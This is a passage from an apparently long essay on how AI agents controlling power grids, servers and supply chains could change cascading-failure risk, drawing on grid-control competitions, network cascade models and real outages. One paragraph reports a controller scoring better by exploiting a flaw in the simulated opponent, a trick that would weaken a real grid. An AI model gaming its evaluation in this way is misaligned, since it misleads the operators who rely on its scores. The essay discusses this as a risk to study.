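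In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory applies to only a very small category of accidents and defines its terms poorly. The sceptics could therefore be right about most failures even if Perrow is right about a few.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal, where the military had strict discipline, many back-ups and strong reasons to avoid an accident. In *The limits of safety*, he uncovered a number of dangerous incidents and concluded that redundancy, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the arsenal safe. A separate conference paper, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons: extra safety devices often create hidden shared faults, tight coupling spreads failures quickly, and people protect their own group's interests, which limits what the organisation learns.

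The chemical industry seems to have a similar problem with learning. Bridges and colleagues say that companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident that causes a loss, but that they actually report about two. Good habits can also lapse suddenly. Before the US Navy submarine *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing boat, two crew members failed to question their commanding officer's actions, although their jobs required it. APSF (2003), a patient safety foundation, describes this as a culture of reliability that disappeared within hours. Control room staff might be just as reluctant to challenge an agent with an excellent record.

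Sagan's evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because a near miss can show either that the defences worked or that everyone was lucky. Sagan concedes, in a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the military had "more success than we should have reasonably expected". Sagan also warns that extra guards at nuclear plants can backfire. Bunn replies in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that this is a reason to plan carefully, but doesn't show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

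### Leveson's criticism of both sides

The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks both camps misunderstand the systems they argue about. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that Perrow's classification predicts accident rates badly. He classes commercial aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet they rarely crash, while mining ranks fairly low and has always been dangerous. Perrow treats coupling as a property of a whole industry, but engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a particular design.

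The reliability researchers picked organisations with good records, so their studies cannot show that the practices they observed caused the success. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, and that peacetime aircraft carriers can delay or divert planes. Both also used technology that had changed slowly and that their staff understood almost completely. A company installing AI agents to cut costs would have neither that slack nor such familiar technology, so the carriers' record is weak evidence of how well it would do.

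Leveson and colleagues also separate reliability from safety. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs normally produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, but the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. A back-up computer running the same software would have made the same error. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers doesn't capture this kind of accident, and an agent could cause one even if all its actions passed their checks. Leveson and colleagues therefore rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe. They prefer to remove hazards, loosen coupling and use interlocks.

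They also explain why the sailor's authority to stop a landing is hard to copy. At sea, aborting a landing is almost always safe, so the sailor doesn't need to know what the rest of the fleet is doing. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly too close to a plane taking off from another runway. Power grids are more like the airport, because disconnecting a line to protect it pushes its power onto other lines. A warehouse could let an agent stop a conveyor belt whenever it detected a problem, but a grid company would need the agent to check the whole network before opening a breaker.

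## The case that AI control would make collapses rarer

Many grid researchers want more AI in control rooms because they think it would prevent blackouts. Human dispatchers often don't have time to check the whole network before they open a breaker, and software might. These researchers are comparing agents with the busy people and fixed rules that run grids today, not claiming that agents would be free of mistakes.

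Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL2Grid* that AI control would make grid collapses rarer. Several of them work for the grid operators RTE in France, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, and batteries and other small devices give operators more to track. Grids therefore have to respond faster and under more uncertainty, which strains the people running them.

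They also think people make little use of a way to reroute power that costs almost nothing. Each line, generator and customer connection at a typical substation can attach to either of two busbars, and moving one to the other busbar changes the routes power takes. There are too many possible arrangements to try them all. A substation with four lines, two generators and one customer connection has seven elements and 128 possible assignments. Half are mirror images of the other half, and the formula in *RL2Grid* removes nine more, leaving 55. One substation on a larger test grid can have more than 65,000. Human operators mostly repeat arrangements that have worked before. E.ON's dispatchers were making this kind of move when they set off the 2006 blackout.

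### Running a grid as a competition

RTE began the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions to find out whether software could do better. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first, which started in May 2019 and lasted six weeks. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the design paper for a later edition, reports that the test grid had 20 lines in 2019 and 59 in 2020.

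*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the 2020 competition, which attracted over 300 participants. An agent had to run a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps while demand and renewable output changed and maintenance took lines out of service. On one track, an automated opponent also disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. On the other, agents faced mixes of power stations they had not trained on.

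The agents could switch lines and substation connections, or change how much power generators produced (redispatching). Redispatching is expensive because the grid company has to pay for the changed plans. Lines disconnected automatically if they stayed overloaded for too long. The run ended in a blackout as soon as any customers lost power.

An agent scored 0 if it did no better than leaving the grid alone and 80 if it completed every week. It could earn up to 20 more points by cutting costs. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with 59 points on the track with the opponent. The organisers' expert system, a program that follows hand-written rules, scored about 25.

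Most of the leading agents used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. A typical one made each decision in three steps:

1. If no line was close to its limit, it did nothing, or put the grid back in its usual arrangement.
2. If a line was close to its limit, a trained neural network picked the most promising actions from a shortlist. Baidu's team had cut more than 70,000 possible actions to 1,000.
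3. The agent tried the best few in a simulator and carried out the one that worked best.

These agents are much narrower than the language-model agents that companies now connect to their computers. They choose from a fixed list of grid actions and cannot rewrite a script or change a password, so their record is weak evidence of how a general-purpose agent would behave with the same access.

The 2020 results were also weakest when renewables supplied more of the power, which is where the case for AI depends most on strong results. On the track with changing power sources, there were seven test weeks out of 24 that no agent completed. Renewables supplied about 27% or 32% of the power in all seven, the highest shares in the test. Three of the seven began with so many overloads that completing them may have been impossible.

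### Results from 2026

Agents have since come close to solving the smallest test grid, which has 14 substations. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested several methods over four-week runs. With no intervention, the grid lasted 10.5% of the run on average. PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, raised this to 40.3%, and a version with better tuning and built-in rules reached 91.8%. The best agent used tree search, which looks several moves ahead, and lasted 98.4%. One older learning method did worse than doing nothing, lasting only 1.1%. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026), the best agent completed 96.7% of runs it had not seen before on a grid of the same size.

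Larger grids are much harder to control. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a second neural network to predict how risky each action was, and used its predictions to narrow the choice of actions. The table gives the average share of a week that each controller kept the grid running.

| Controller | 14 substations | 36 substations | 118 substations |
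|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 83% | 69% | 6% |
| PPO with risk predictions | 100% | 88% | 22% |
| Adapted winner of the 2023 competition | not tested | not tested | 36% |

Size is only part of the reason for the drop, because the largest grid also had an opponent that could disconnect three lines at once. Dogoulis and Cordy allowed their own agent only one action at a time and stopped the 2023 winner from redispatching generators. They also tested on only five weeks per grid. Still, a score on 14 substations is a poor guide to performance on 118, and real transmission networks have thousands.

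The optimists' best evidence is *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, November 2026), which describes a controller built for the latest edition of the competition, again on a 118-substation grid. The controller could redispatch generators and use batteries as well as switch connections. It completed 189 of 208 weeks in the final test. In the team's own runs, it completed 706 of 764, compared with 152 for doing nothing. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, well within the five-minute length of each step.

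All these baselines are programs, so the results don't show how many of the same weeks experienced control-room operators would have completed. Operators would surely do better than a baseline that does nothing. The claim that AI would make collapses rarer than they are today needs a comparison with those operators.

### Why the winners check their actions first

The November controller generates candidate actions with standard engineering formulas, simulates the next ten minutes for most of them and picks the best. It doesn't use a learned decision rule. Krame Kadurha and colleagues had tried adding learned parts to earlier versions. Software that learned to propose actions brought no detectable gain, and a neural network that acted without the simulated comparison performed worse after training than before.

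In 2020, every top-ten agent on both tracks also checked its actions in a simulator. Marot and colleagues conclude that the teams did not fully trust decisions based on learning alone. The runner-up on one track, which used no learning, simulated 200 hand-picked actions and finished less than two points behind Baidu.

Checking proposals in simulation made a component of the November controller useful, though it was dangerous by itself. The component is a conventional optimisation program that adjusts generators and batteries using simplified physics. When it ran the grid alone, it completed 70 weeks, fewer than doing nothing. The full controller tests the program's proposals in a more accurate simulation and can reject the bad ones. It completed 706 weeks with the program and 631 when the team removed it.

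The same should hold for learning. A neural network can search a huge number of options quickly, and a bad suggestion does little harm if the simulator rejects it. Zetto and colleagues suspect that most of the "intelligence" in grid control lies in search and knowledge of physics. But on the 36-substation grid, simulating every candidate took Dogoulis and Cordy about 200 times as long per decision as using their risk predictions.

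Baidu's agent shows what can go wrong even with a check. During one simulated December week, the opponent cut a major line at 6 a.m. The agent kept the grid running for four hours with 20 actions, some in sequences too long for human operators to analyse easily. The organisers called these moves super-human. The agent then failed after another disconnection that they thought a human could probably have handled.

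Marot and colleagues therefore recommend such agents as assistants to operators. The European project AI4REALNET (2026) likewise presents its learning agents as an "AI Assistant" with an alarm function. A project description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, attributes the slow uptake of AI to operators' reluctance to use methods they cannot fully understand or trust.

### What the simulators leave out

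A simulator can only reject an action if it models the way that action would go wrong. In the 2026 competition, a line disconnects after more than three consecutive overloaded steps, or immediately if it carries more than twice its limit. Simulated relays always follow this rule, but real relays sometimes trip when they shouldn't, and their settings may differ from what the operator believes, as E.ON's dispatchers found out in 2006.

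The five-minute steps are also too long to capture some collapses. The hypothetical blackout that began with cheaper reserves took less than a minute, so it would have begun and ended between two of an agent's decisions.

Rare events are another problem, because agents can cope badly with trouble they never met in training. The opponent in the 2026 competition can cut only 22 of the grid's 186 lines, and no more than one per region at a time. One 2020 agent that had trained without an opponent scored 58 on a test without one and 19 on a test with one. Baidu's winning agent, which had trained against the opponent, fell only from 71 to 61. Engineers can train agents on any danger they think of, but not on the unforeseen combinations that cause Perrow's normal accidents.

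A controller can even score well by doing something that would make a real grid less secure. The opponent in the 2026 competition cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues noticed this and had their controller keep one such line disconnected in each region. Over the 764 runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed weeks from 679 to 706. Lightning can strike whether or not a line is already out, so on a real grid the trick would only remove a spare path for the power. The team is open about this. People found this loophole, but an agent that learns from the score could find a similar one without anybody noticing.

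Most of this research also assumes a single controller that sees the whole grid. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) points out that control of real grids is often divided, and offers a test for several agents working together. Until agents do well on such tests, the survival results barely address the dangers of interacting agents.

### Fewer small blackouts, but more large ones

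If agents can keep a stressed grid running, the grid company can keep that ability as extra safety, or it can use it to carry more power over the same lines and put off building new ones. The second choice saves money but uses up the spare capacity that stops failures from spreading.

*A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) explains why this could be dangerous. In models of cascading failure, the risk of a cascade rises sharply at a critical level of loading. At that level, blackout sizes follow a power law, so very large blackouts are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

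*Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, by Newman, Carreras and colleagues, simulates a grid that its owners keep upgrading, to study what happens when people try to reduce blackouts. The theory is that two pressures hold a grid near the critical level. Growing demand and the wish to save money push the loading up, and each blackout leads engineers to strengthen the part that failed. If better control prevents the small blackouts, the owners get fewer warnings about weak parts, and the loading can keep rising. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) quotes a conclusion from this line of research that some ways of suppressing small blackouts "could ultimately increase the risk of large blackouts".

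An invented example shows how a company could miss the change. Small blackouts here cut off 5,000 customers each, and large ones 10 million.

| Who runs the grid | Small blackouts | Large blackouts | Average customers cut off per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and fixed rules | 20 a year | 1 in 50 years | 300,000 |
| An agent, with the same slack | 10 a year | 1 in 100 years | 150,000 |
| An agent, with less slack | 15 a year | 1 in 20 years | 575,000 |

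With less slack, the agent has a quarter fewer small blackouts than people do, but it cuts off almost twice as many customers on average. The company would probably not find out for years, because there is about a 77% chance that the first five years pass without a large blackout. The competitions can't reveal this trade-off either, because a run ends when the first customers lose power. The number of completed weeks therefore measures how often collapses begin but not how far they would spread.

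The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* also cites an analysis by Hines and colleagues, who found that large US blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006 despite efforts to prevent them. This fits the theory, but other causes could also explain it. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* examines 19 years of North American blackouts and questions whether grids drift towards a critical point by themselves, as a growing pile of sand does before it slides. Even if they don't, an agent told to save money could push a grid there.

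The goal a company gives its agent therefore matters a great deal. Zetto and colleagues got their best result by rewarding the agent only for keeping the grid running. A reward that mixed operating costs with several other aims cut average survival from 98% of the four weeks to 56%. This shows that a good record under one goal may not carry over to another. It doesn't prove that the agent traded safety for savings, because they think the extra aims interfered with the search.

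A company could also require its agent to keep as much slack as human operators did. The November controller already has a modest rule of this kind, which shifts production between generators so that they keep more room to reduce their output. Without the rule, it completed 697 weeks instead of 706, a difference small enough to be chance. Week-long tests are unlikely to show the benefit of slack that matters only once in several decades, so a company that judged its agent by such tests could easily decide to do without the slack.

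## How much coupling turns a local failure into a collapse

A grid company that gives up slack may see no consequences for years before an ordinary failure spreads much further than such failures used to. Researchers have built several mathematical models of how this happens, which differ in their details, but most have a critical point.

### Machines that share a load

Suppose identical servers split a stream of requests evenly, and each runs at a fraction *u* of its capacity. If a fraction *f* of them fail, each survivor has to run at *u*/(1 − *f*) of its capacity, which is more than it can handle when *f* is greater than 1 − *u*. Because the survivors are identical, they all overload together.

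| Capacity in use | Servers that can fail safely | Load on each survivor if one more fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 125% |
| 80% | 2 | 114% |
| 90% | 1 | 113% |
| 95% | 0 | 106% |

An agent told to cut costs could raise server use from 80% to 90% of capacity, and the company would need 11% fewer servers for the same work. But the system could then survive only one server failure instead of two. Even at 80%, an agent that restarted three of the ten servers at once to install an update would overload the other seven.

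Retried requests make this worse. If they add 20% to the traffic, servers that normally run at 80% of capacity run at 96%, and losing any one of them overloads the rest. Microsoft 365, the online office service, has had an outage caused by shared load. Engineers can prevent total collapse by having servers refuse requests beyond their capacity, a form of load shedding. Some customers then get an error message, but the servers stay up.

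### How many failures each failure causes

Most infrastructure is less uniform than ten identical servers. The branching model, which statisticians first used for family trees, summarises the spread of failures in one number, λ, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One failure causes λ more, those cause λ² more, and so on. As long as λ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

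1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The right-hand column below assumes that each failure causes others independently and at random (a Poisson distribution with mean λ), so the chance that it causes none is e^(−λ).

| λ | Expected total failures | First failures that cause nothing further |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

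As λ rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the average cascade becomes twenty times larger, but the share of faults that stay isolated falls only from 45% to 37%. Control room staff would probably not notice the difference from day to day. Above 1 the sum has no limit, so a cascade can continue until no equipment is left to fail or something stops it. Many cascades still die out early (about 69% at λ = 1.2).

The effect of agents therefore depends heavily on the system they join. If they add 0.05 to a λ of 0.5, the expected total rises from 2 to 2.2. If they add 0.05 to a λ of 0.9, the expected total doubles from 10 to 20. Agents could also lower λ, for example by relieving an overloaded line before its relay trips.

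Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, estimated λ from nine years of outages on a real grid of about 200 lines, then used the branching model to predict how often cascades of each size should occur. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, also estimated it from utility records. A single λ is a simplification, because λ can change during a cascade. After five lines have failed, the remaining ones carry more power than they did after the first failure.

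### Spare capacity and busy junctions

The branching model ignores the shape of the network. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, put it back in. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route between them, and a node's normal load *L* is the number of these routes that pass through it. Its capacity is

*C* = (1 + α) × *L*

where α is the spare capacity. When α is 0.25, every node normally runs at 80% of its limit, and when α is 1, at 50%. Motter and Lai remove one node, work out the new shortest routes, remove every node that is now over its limit, and repeat until no more nodes fail.

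| Network | Spare capacity (α) | Node removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 nodes with three links each | 5% | Any | No cascade |
| 5,000 nodes, a few with very many links | 5% | One of the busiest | Less than 10% of the network stays connected |
| A sparser network of the same kind | 20% | One of the busiest | More than 60% of nodes lost |
| Western US power grid, 4,941 nodes | 100% | One of the busiest | More than half of the network lost |
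| Western US power grid | 100% | One at random | No large cascade |

Spare capacity helps, but uneven load matters more. A network whose nodes all carry similar loads survives with 5% spare capacity, while one that depends on a few busy nodes can collapse with far more. Unlike the attacks Motter and Lai studied, an agent's mistakes are not aimed at anything. But a company gains most from an agent at its busiest junctions, and if it installs agents there, their mistakes will happen there too and the reassuring last row will not apply.

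Witthaut and Timme (2015), in *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures*, applied the same model to links. They found that, with 50% spare capacity, losing one link could overload others far from it. An agent that checked only the lines next to the one it was about to open would miss these overloads.

### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Suppose each grid failure causes, on average, 0.5 further grid failures and 0.3 data network failures, and each data network failure causes 0.5 further data network failures and 0.3 grid failures. An engineer who looked only at the grid would expect one failure to lead to a total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, including the first. The total across both networks is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

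Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out an extreme version of this. They take two large random networks and pair every node in one with a node in the other, so that if either fails, its partner fails too. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network. The cascade then goes back and forth:

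1. Some nodes in network A fail, and their partners in network B fail with them.
2. The losses cut other nodes in A off from the main cluster, so those fail as well.
3. Their partners in B fail, which breaks B into pieces.
4. Nodes in the smaller pieces of B fail and take more of A with them.

The result follows from two short equations. Let *k* be the average number of links per node, *p* the fraction of nodes that survive the first failure, and *P* the fraction still working at the end. For a single network,

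*P* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kP*))

The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. With two networks, a node needs such a link in both, so the bracket appears twice:

*P* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kP*))²

When *P* is small, the right-hand side of the first equation is about *pkP*, so a small working cluster can exist whenever *pk* is above 1, and it shrinks gradually to nothing as *p* falls to 1/*k*. The right-hand side of the second equation is about *pk²P²*, which is much smaller than *P* when *P* is small. Small clusters therefore can't survive, and when *p* falls to about 2.46/*k*, the working cluster drops abruptly from about 1.26/*k* of the nodes to none.

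| Links per node | One network collapses after losing | Two dependent networks collapse after losing | Still working just before that collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 18% | 42% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% | 31% |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 21% |
| 10 | 90% | 75% | 13% |

Well-connected hubs make a single network more robust to random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs make paired networks with the same average number of links more vulnerable, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. A later review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), contrasts the gradual breakdown of isolated networks with the abrupt collapse of interdependent ones.

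Real dependence is weaker than this. A transmission line keeps carrying power when a nearby server fails, and many telephone exchanges have batteries. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) therefore also covers partly dependent networks. As the dependence weakens, each network behaves more like an isolated one. Agents can add dependence because they need computers, communications and electricity to work. Installing an agent at a substation adds little if staff can still run the substation by hand when the agent goes offline, but much more if the company has let those staff go.

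### The objection that network maps mislead

Electricity flows according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, the basic equations of electric circuits, rather than along the shortest route. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) argue that purely topological models, which use only the map of connections, can therefore mislead people about real grids. Many of these models move a failed substation's load to its neighbours, but in a real grid the power may take a different path, and one of the neighbours may carry none of it.

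Hines and colleagues tested this on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard 300-node test grid. They removed up to ten substations at a time, either at random or starting with the most important by some measure. For each set of removals, they calculated the damage to the grid's map of connections, then simulated the blackout with simplified circuit equations and relays. One damage measure was connectivity loss, the average share of power stations that a place can no longer reach.

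Across individual simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was only 0.477. Many failures that reduced connectivity by less than 10% still caused very large blackouts. The correlation was just 0.210 for random removals, which are the most like an agent's mistakes, so connectivity loss is a poor predictor of blackout size in the cases that matter most for this scenario.

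The choice of model can also change which substations seem to need protection. An earlier topological study concluded that attacks on substations carrying little power could cause disproportionate damage, and it drew attention from the press and government. In Hines and colleagues' simulations, removing the ten substations carrying the least power blacked out 5% of demand on average. Random removals blacked out 20%, and removing the ten busiest blacked out 72%.

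That last result agrees with Motter and Lai's general point that busy nodes matter most. Hines and colleagues did not test Motter and Lai's cascade model or the paired networks of Buldyrev and colleagues, but both models leave out the circuit laws. They help explain why a collapse can be sudden, but a threshold like 2.46/*k* is not a sound basis for deciding how many agents a real grid can take.

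### A small set of vulnerable lines

Motter, who had written the shortest-route model with Lai, met much of this objection in a 2017 paper with Yang and Nishikawa, *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, by simulating the physics. They used 46 snapshots of the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines, taken from 2008 to 2013 and covering different seasons and levels of demand. In each simulation they removed three lines, then repeatedly recalculated the power flows and let overloaded lines heat up until one failed. They checked the sizes of the simulated cascades against records of real outages.

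Line failures are either primary, in which the line itself goes out of service, or secondary, in which it goes dead because other lines have failed. Only 10.8% of the links between substations ever had a primary failure, and 2.16% of the links accounted for about 85% of all primary failures. Even fewer lines were vulnerable under any one set of conditions, with an average of 48 out of 7,637 in Texas.

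Large cascades, which cut off at least 300 megawatts, tended to start closer to these vulnerable lines than small cascades did, and their three initial failures tended to be closer together. The same three failures could do no damage in one snapshot and cause a large cascade in another, and the average cascade size varied by a factor of 10 to 100 depending on conditions.

*Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), by the same researchers, reports that certain sets of lines, some of them surprisingly large, tend to fail in the same cascades. A company that estimated each line's risk of failure separately would underestimate the chance of losing many together.

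This makes the danger from agents easier to manage in one respect, because a grid company could let an agent switch most lines freely and require approval near the vulnerable ones. But the list of vulnerable lines changes with the season and the level of demand, and Yang and colleagues warn that strengthening these lines could make others vulnerable. An agent that rearranged the grid every few minutes could also make other lines vulnerable, so the company would have to keep recalculating the list. The simulations follow overheated lines and leave out some other ways that real grids fail, including unstable voltage, which played a central part in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

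### How automated reordering amplifies demand

In logistics, disturbances usually spread through orders rather than overloads. Small changes in what customers buy can become large swings in orders at the factory, even when no one makes a mistake. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect.

Suppose an agent at a shop keeps enough stock for *T* days of sales and assumes that tomorrow's sales will equal today's. Each day it replaces what it sold and adjusts the stock to the new forecast. If *D* is today's sales and *D′* is yesterday's, it orders

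*D* + *T* × (*D* − *D′*)

When sales rise by 10 crates, the order rises by 10 × (1 + *T*). The wholesaler's agent sees only the shop's order, treats it as demand and applies the same rule. After *m* stages, the rise on the first day is

10 × (1 + *T*)^*m*

Suppose *T* = 1 in a supply chain with a shop, a wholesaler and a factory. Customers go from buying 100 crates a day to buying 110. For simplicity, every order reaches the next company on the same day.

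| | Before | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 100 | 120 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 180 | 60 | 120 | 110 |

A 10% rise in sales makes the factory raise output by 80%, from 100 crates to 180, then cut it to 60 the next day. If each stage held two days of stock, the factory would raise output by 270 crates on the first day instead of 80.

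The swing in the table dies out by itself within four days, but it could last much longer if the factory could make only 150 crates a day. The wholesaler would then get less than it ordered, and if its agent ordered extra to be sure of getting enough, it would send the factory an even more misleading signal.

People who reorder by hand make the same mistake. Agents could make the problem worse by reacting to every daily change where a person might have waited a week, but they could also reduce it. If each agent moved its forecast only a fifth of the way towards the latest sales, the factory's first-day rise would be 17 crates. If every company could see what customers bought, each stage would add 10 crates for its own stock instead of multiplying the rise, and the factory would make 40 extra crates on the first day. Holding less stock also reduces the swing, but leaves less in the stockroom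 when a truck fails to arrive.

### The Virginia data centres

According to NERC's *Incident Review*, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, causing a short circuit. Relays cleared the fault, and automatic equipment at both ends of the line then tried to reconnect it three times. Because the fault was permanent, the grid had six short circuits in 82 seconds. The relays cleared each one correctly within 66 milliseconds, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

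Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries or generators. Many also count the dips and, typically after three in a minute, move the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. In total the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it.

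Grid planners had prepared to lose that much generation at once, but not that much demand. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, so operators switched off equipment that supports it. Customers kept their power, so this was a near miss.

The event is the closest real example of the mechanism, although it involved no AI agent with operational control. Each data centre protected its own equipment successfully. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that "no individual setting was wrong". The industry had copied the same designs from site to site, and nobody had coordinated them with the way utilities reconnect lines. Savalia wants data centre companies to help write the new settings, and so has an interest in the outcome, but NERC's findings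 support this diagnosis.

Most of the 2024 loss was a shared reaction to one signal, not a chain of failures. A larger event on 22 July 2026 had a chain as well. According to PJM, which operates the regional grid, a mechanical failure took out another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and 2,970 megawatts of data centres switched to backup power. Losing that demand pushed the voltage up, and the high voltage drove off another 1,099 megawatts. PJM brought supply and demand back within the permitted range in nine minutes. (The two waves add up to more than PJM's total of about 3,800 megawatts, so the figures are approximate.)

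Dividing the second wave by the first, both in megawatts, gives a rough λ of 0.37. This estimate comes from only one event, and the ratio would not stay fixed if more data centres joined the same part of the grid, because a bigger first wave would raise the voltage further and more sites would reach the level at which they disconnect.

NERC ended its 2024 investigation with open questions, such as whether large electricity users should have to follow its standards at all. It took until 2026 to act on them:

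- On 4 May, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, which lists "essential actions" and required replies by 3 August. NERC's alert also covers companies that have no computational load yet but could receive a request to connect one.
- On 16 July, six days before the larger event, the federal regulator FERC, in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by 31 December and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027.
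- In October, the draft standards passed NERC's final ballot. They would apply to computational loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*.
- In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC, as Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports.

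PJM expected NERC's first standards to leave out the most direct remedy, a minimum dip in voltage or frequency that a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. It expected NERC to add this in 2027. PJM's own proposal (2026), filed on 16 November, is meant to keep data centres connected during routine faults. More than two years after the first event, the common settings that caused it were therefore only partly under control, even though engineers understood the cause and the repair mostly required coordination.

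### How to tell whether agents raise λ

A grid company can estimate λ from its outage records. It sorts outages into cascades, usually by how close together they occurred, and counts how many came first and how many followed. Then

λ = 1 − (first outages ÷ all outages)

If 1,000 first outages led to 250 more, λ is 1 − 1,000/1,250 = 0.2. The company could compare λ with and without agents in charge by having the agents act in some weeks and only advise in others, chosen at random. This would be more informative than a before-and-after comparison, which could mislead the company because demand and weather change too.

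The main difficulty is the amount of data. With 1,000 first outages in each group, the company would probably detect a rise in λ from 0.2 to 0.25. With 100 in each, chance variation would hide it. Large cascades are rarer still, so the company would also need measurements that give an earlier warning:

- **Slack.** The company can record how close each line is to its limit and how often the grid would fail the N-1 test. If these margins shrink after agents arrive, λ will probably rise later.
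- **Simulated faults.** Engineers can replay the same failures with the agents switched on and off, especially near the vulnerable lines, and count what follows. The simulation has to include real relay settings and the communications the agents rely on.
- **Simultaneous actions.** Suppose 50 agents each switch their site to backup power in 2% of disturbances. If they acted independently, ten or more would switch together about once in 20 million disturbances. Seeing it even once would show that they share a trigger.
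- **Swings in orders.** In a supply chain, each company can divide the variance of its orders by the variance of its sales. A ratio above 1 means that it is amplifying demand.

The simultaneous-action test could have exposed the problem in Virginia early, since smaller groups of data centres with the same settings should have disconnected together during smaller faults. But the test requires companies to share their logs, because nothing in a single data centre's logs would look unusual.

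Ren and Dobson's outage records and Yang and colleagues' grid data both date from before companies could install AI agents. They can help set a baseline for grids without agents, but λ varies so much with loading that each company needs its own baseline and has to start recording outages before the agents take control.

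## Outages caused by automated updates and configuration changes

For years, cloud companies have let software reconfigure their networks without human approval, so their outages are the best real evidence of how problems can spread after a program with wide authority makes a reasonable-looking change. Most of this software follows fixed rules, so its record is a poor guide to what an AI agent would choose to do.

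### AWS, October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a database called DynamoDB, which many other AWS services use to keep track of their work. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of working machines. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB alone, and the set of working machines changes constantly, so software updates the records.

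AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how that software erased the address of DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Late on 19 October 2025, two of the copies (here A and B) got in each other's way:

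1. A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in force, and began applying it. Unusual delays then held it up.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. B took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. B finished and began its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than its own. At the same time, A applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address, overwriting B's newer one. A's check had been correct when it ran, but was now out of date.
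4. B's clean-up deleted the plan that A had just applied. This removed every address from the record and left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

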